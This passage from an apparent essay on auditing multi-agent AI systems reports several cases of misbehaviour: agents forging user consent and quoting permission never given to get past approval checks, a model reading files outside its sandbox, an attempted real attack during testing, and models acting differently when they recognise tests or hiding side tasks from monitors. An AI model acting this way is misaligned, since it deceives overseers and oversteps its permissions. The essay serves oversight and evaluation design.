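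Anthropic promised to do more after another of its models, Mythos 5, reviewed the draft card. According to the review, the company's behavioural audit covered few multi-agent settings. The review also cited internal reports that Opus 5 could pass on claims from its helper agents without checking them. The September audit consisted of about 4,100 sessions, but that total is weak evidence about collisions if few of the sessions included another agent. If 40 sessions included a collision and none led to an attack, that would rule out only attack rates above about 7%.

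The migration experiment was much closer to what an auditor needs, but Anthropic published it as separate research two months after releasing Mythos 5. A business choosing a model in June could not have used it. Including a collision test in every system card would make the results available at release and make it easier to see whether new models were getting better or worse.

### When an agent recognises the test

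The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), gives auditors a reason to be careful with staged tests, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, evidence from inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

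The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so the figure for collisions could be quite different. For illustration, suppose an agent recognises 43 of 100 staged collisions and attacks in none of them, but attacks in 6 of the other 57. The measured attack rate is 6%, but the rate among collisions the agent didn't recognise as staged is 10.5%. Recognition could also make an agent behave worse, as when Fable 5 decided that simulated customers didn't need their money.

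The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic had tried to find this out for some earlier models by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Mythos Preview then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Suppression didn't dramatically change Mythos 5's behaviour. These results are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic didn't use the method in its most realistic audits of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

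A more direct remedy is to start a test from a real record. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 already included continuations of real sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly. The company could do the same with the maths incident by restoring the shared directory to its state just before the first attack and letting a new model continue. The model would see files and messages that agents had produced in ordinary work, so it would have fewer clues that it was in a test.

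Records of real use avoid the problem almost entirely, and Anthropic calls them its main protection against it. But they contain fewer strange and extreme situations than staged tests do.

### Harm that looks like ordinary traffic

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue did so with valid requests. A monitor that read one agent's record would have found frequent checks for a free place, which are easy to mistake for diligence. The damage would have shown up mainly in the other agents' waiting times. Anderson describes a related problem with deliberate harm, citing research in which monitors that checked each agent separately missed a harmful task split among several.

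The owner of a shared server can measure this kind of harm with a small experiment. Suppose the owner halves the capacity available to Amal's agent during ten-minute periods chosen at random. If Beth's agent completes 50 tasks an hour in those periods and 40 an hour at other times, Amal's agent had been slowing Beth's by about 10 tasks an hour when it could use the extra capacity. Because the periods are random, a busy morning or a slow network is unlikely to explain the difference.

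The experiment shows that Amal's agent slowed Beth's down, but not that it did anything wrong. It may have been using its fair share of a server that was too small for both agents. To find out, the company would need to compare the agent's use with its allowance, and it should tell customers in advance that it runs such checks.

An agent's written reasoning can help show whether it knew about the harm, but auditors shouldn't rely on it too much. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

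### Whose agent was it, and who has the records?

A log usually records an account, which may not identify the agent that used it. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Signed requests and separate identities for agents would help, but an auditor also needs to know who gave the agent its instructions.

Agents can falsify evidence of a user's permission. In one case from Anthropic's monitoring, a helper agent refused to post a code review because another agent's message didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new helper with a message that began by claiming to be from the user and told the helper not to ask for confirmation. A safeguard blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, the new helper's record would have contained what looked like a direct order from a human. In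 another case, Fable 5.1 got past an approval check by quoting permission that the user had never given.

The software that runs the agents should therefore record where each instruction came from, in a log that the agents can't edit. Then an order from Amal and an order from Amal's agent would look different, even if the words were the same.

When agents have different owners, no single log shows everything that happened. Suppose Beth's process stops at 2:14 a.m. Beth can see only that it stopped. The hosting company can see that the command came from Amal's account, and the company that runs Amal's agent can see the agent's reasoning. Neither Beth nor Amal has a right to browse the other's records, and Amal's may contain his customers' details.

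They don't have to exchange everything, though. The hosting company could give the incident a number and ask each side what its records show about process 4121 in the five minutes around 2:14. An independent reviewer could read the replies and tell both owners what happened without revealing either owner's business to the other. The companies would need accurate clocks and an agreement on how long to keep records.

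### What outsiders could do with several companies' agents

Anthropic says that outside evaluators have recently caught problems that its internal tests missed. In one case, a partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic considers the incident minor.

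An evaluator with access to several companies' agents could run collisions that no developer can easily run alone. With one agent from each of four companies, there are six pairings of different agents and four of an agent with a copy of itself. At 120 runs each, the ten pairings would take 1,200 runs. The results would show whether Mythos 5 still reaches truces when the other agent isn't Mythos 5, and which agent usually attacks first when a truce fails. The evaluator should keep some scenarios secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

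Access to several companies' records would also make it possible to estimate how many incidents everyone had missed. Suppose the companies' monitors find 40 cases in which their agents attacked another owner's agent, and the victims' owners separately report 50. If 20 cases are on both lists, the victims' reports include half of the cases that the monitors found. If they also include half of all cases, there were about 100 in total:

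40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The two lists together contain 70 different cases, so about 30 of the estimated 100 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. But a dramatic lockout would probably appear on both lists and a slight slowdown on neither, so the true total would be higher than 100.

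Tests like these carry their own risks. Anderson reports that Mythos 5 attempted a real attack on an open-source project during cybersecurity testing by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. A collision test gives agents an opportunity to attack each other, so the evaluator should run it on machines with no connection to anybody's real work.
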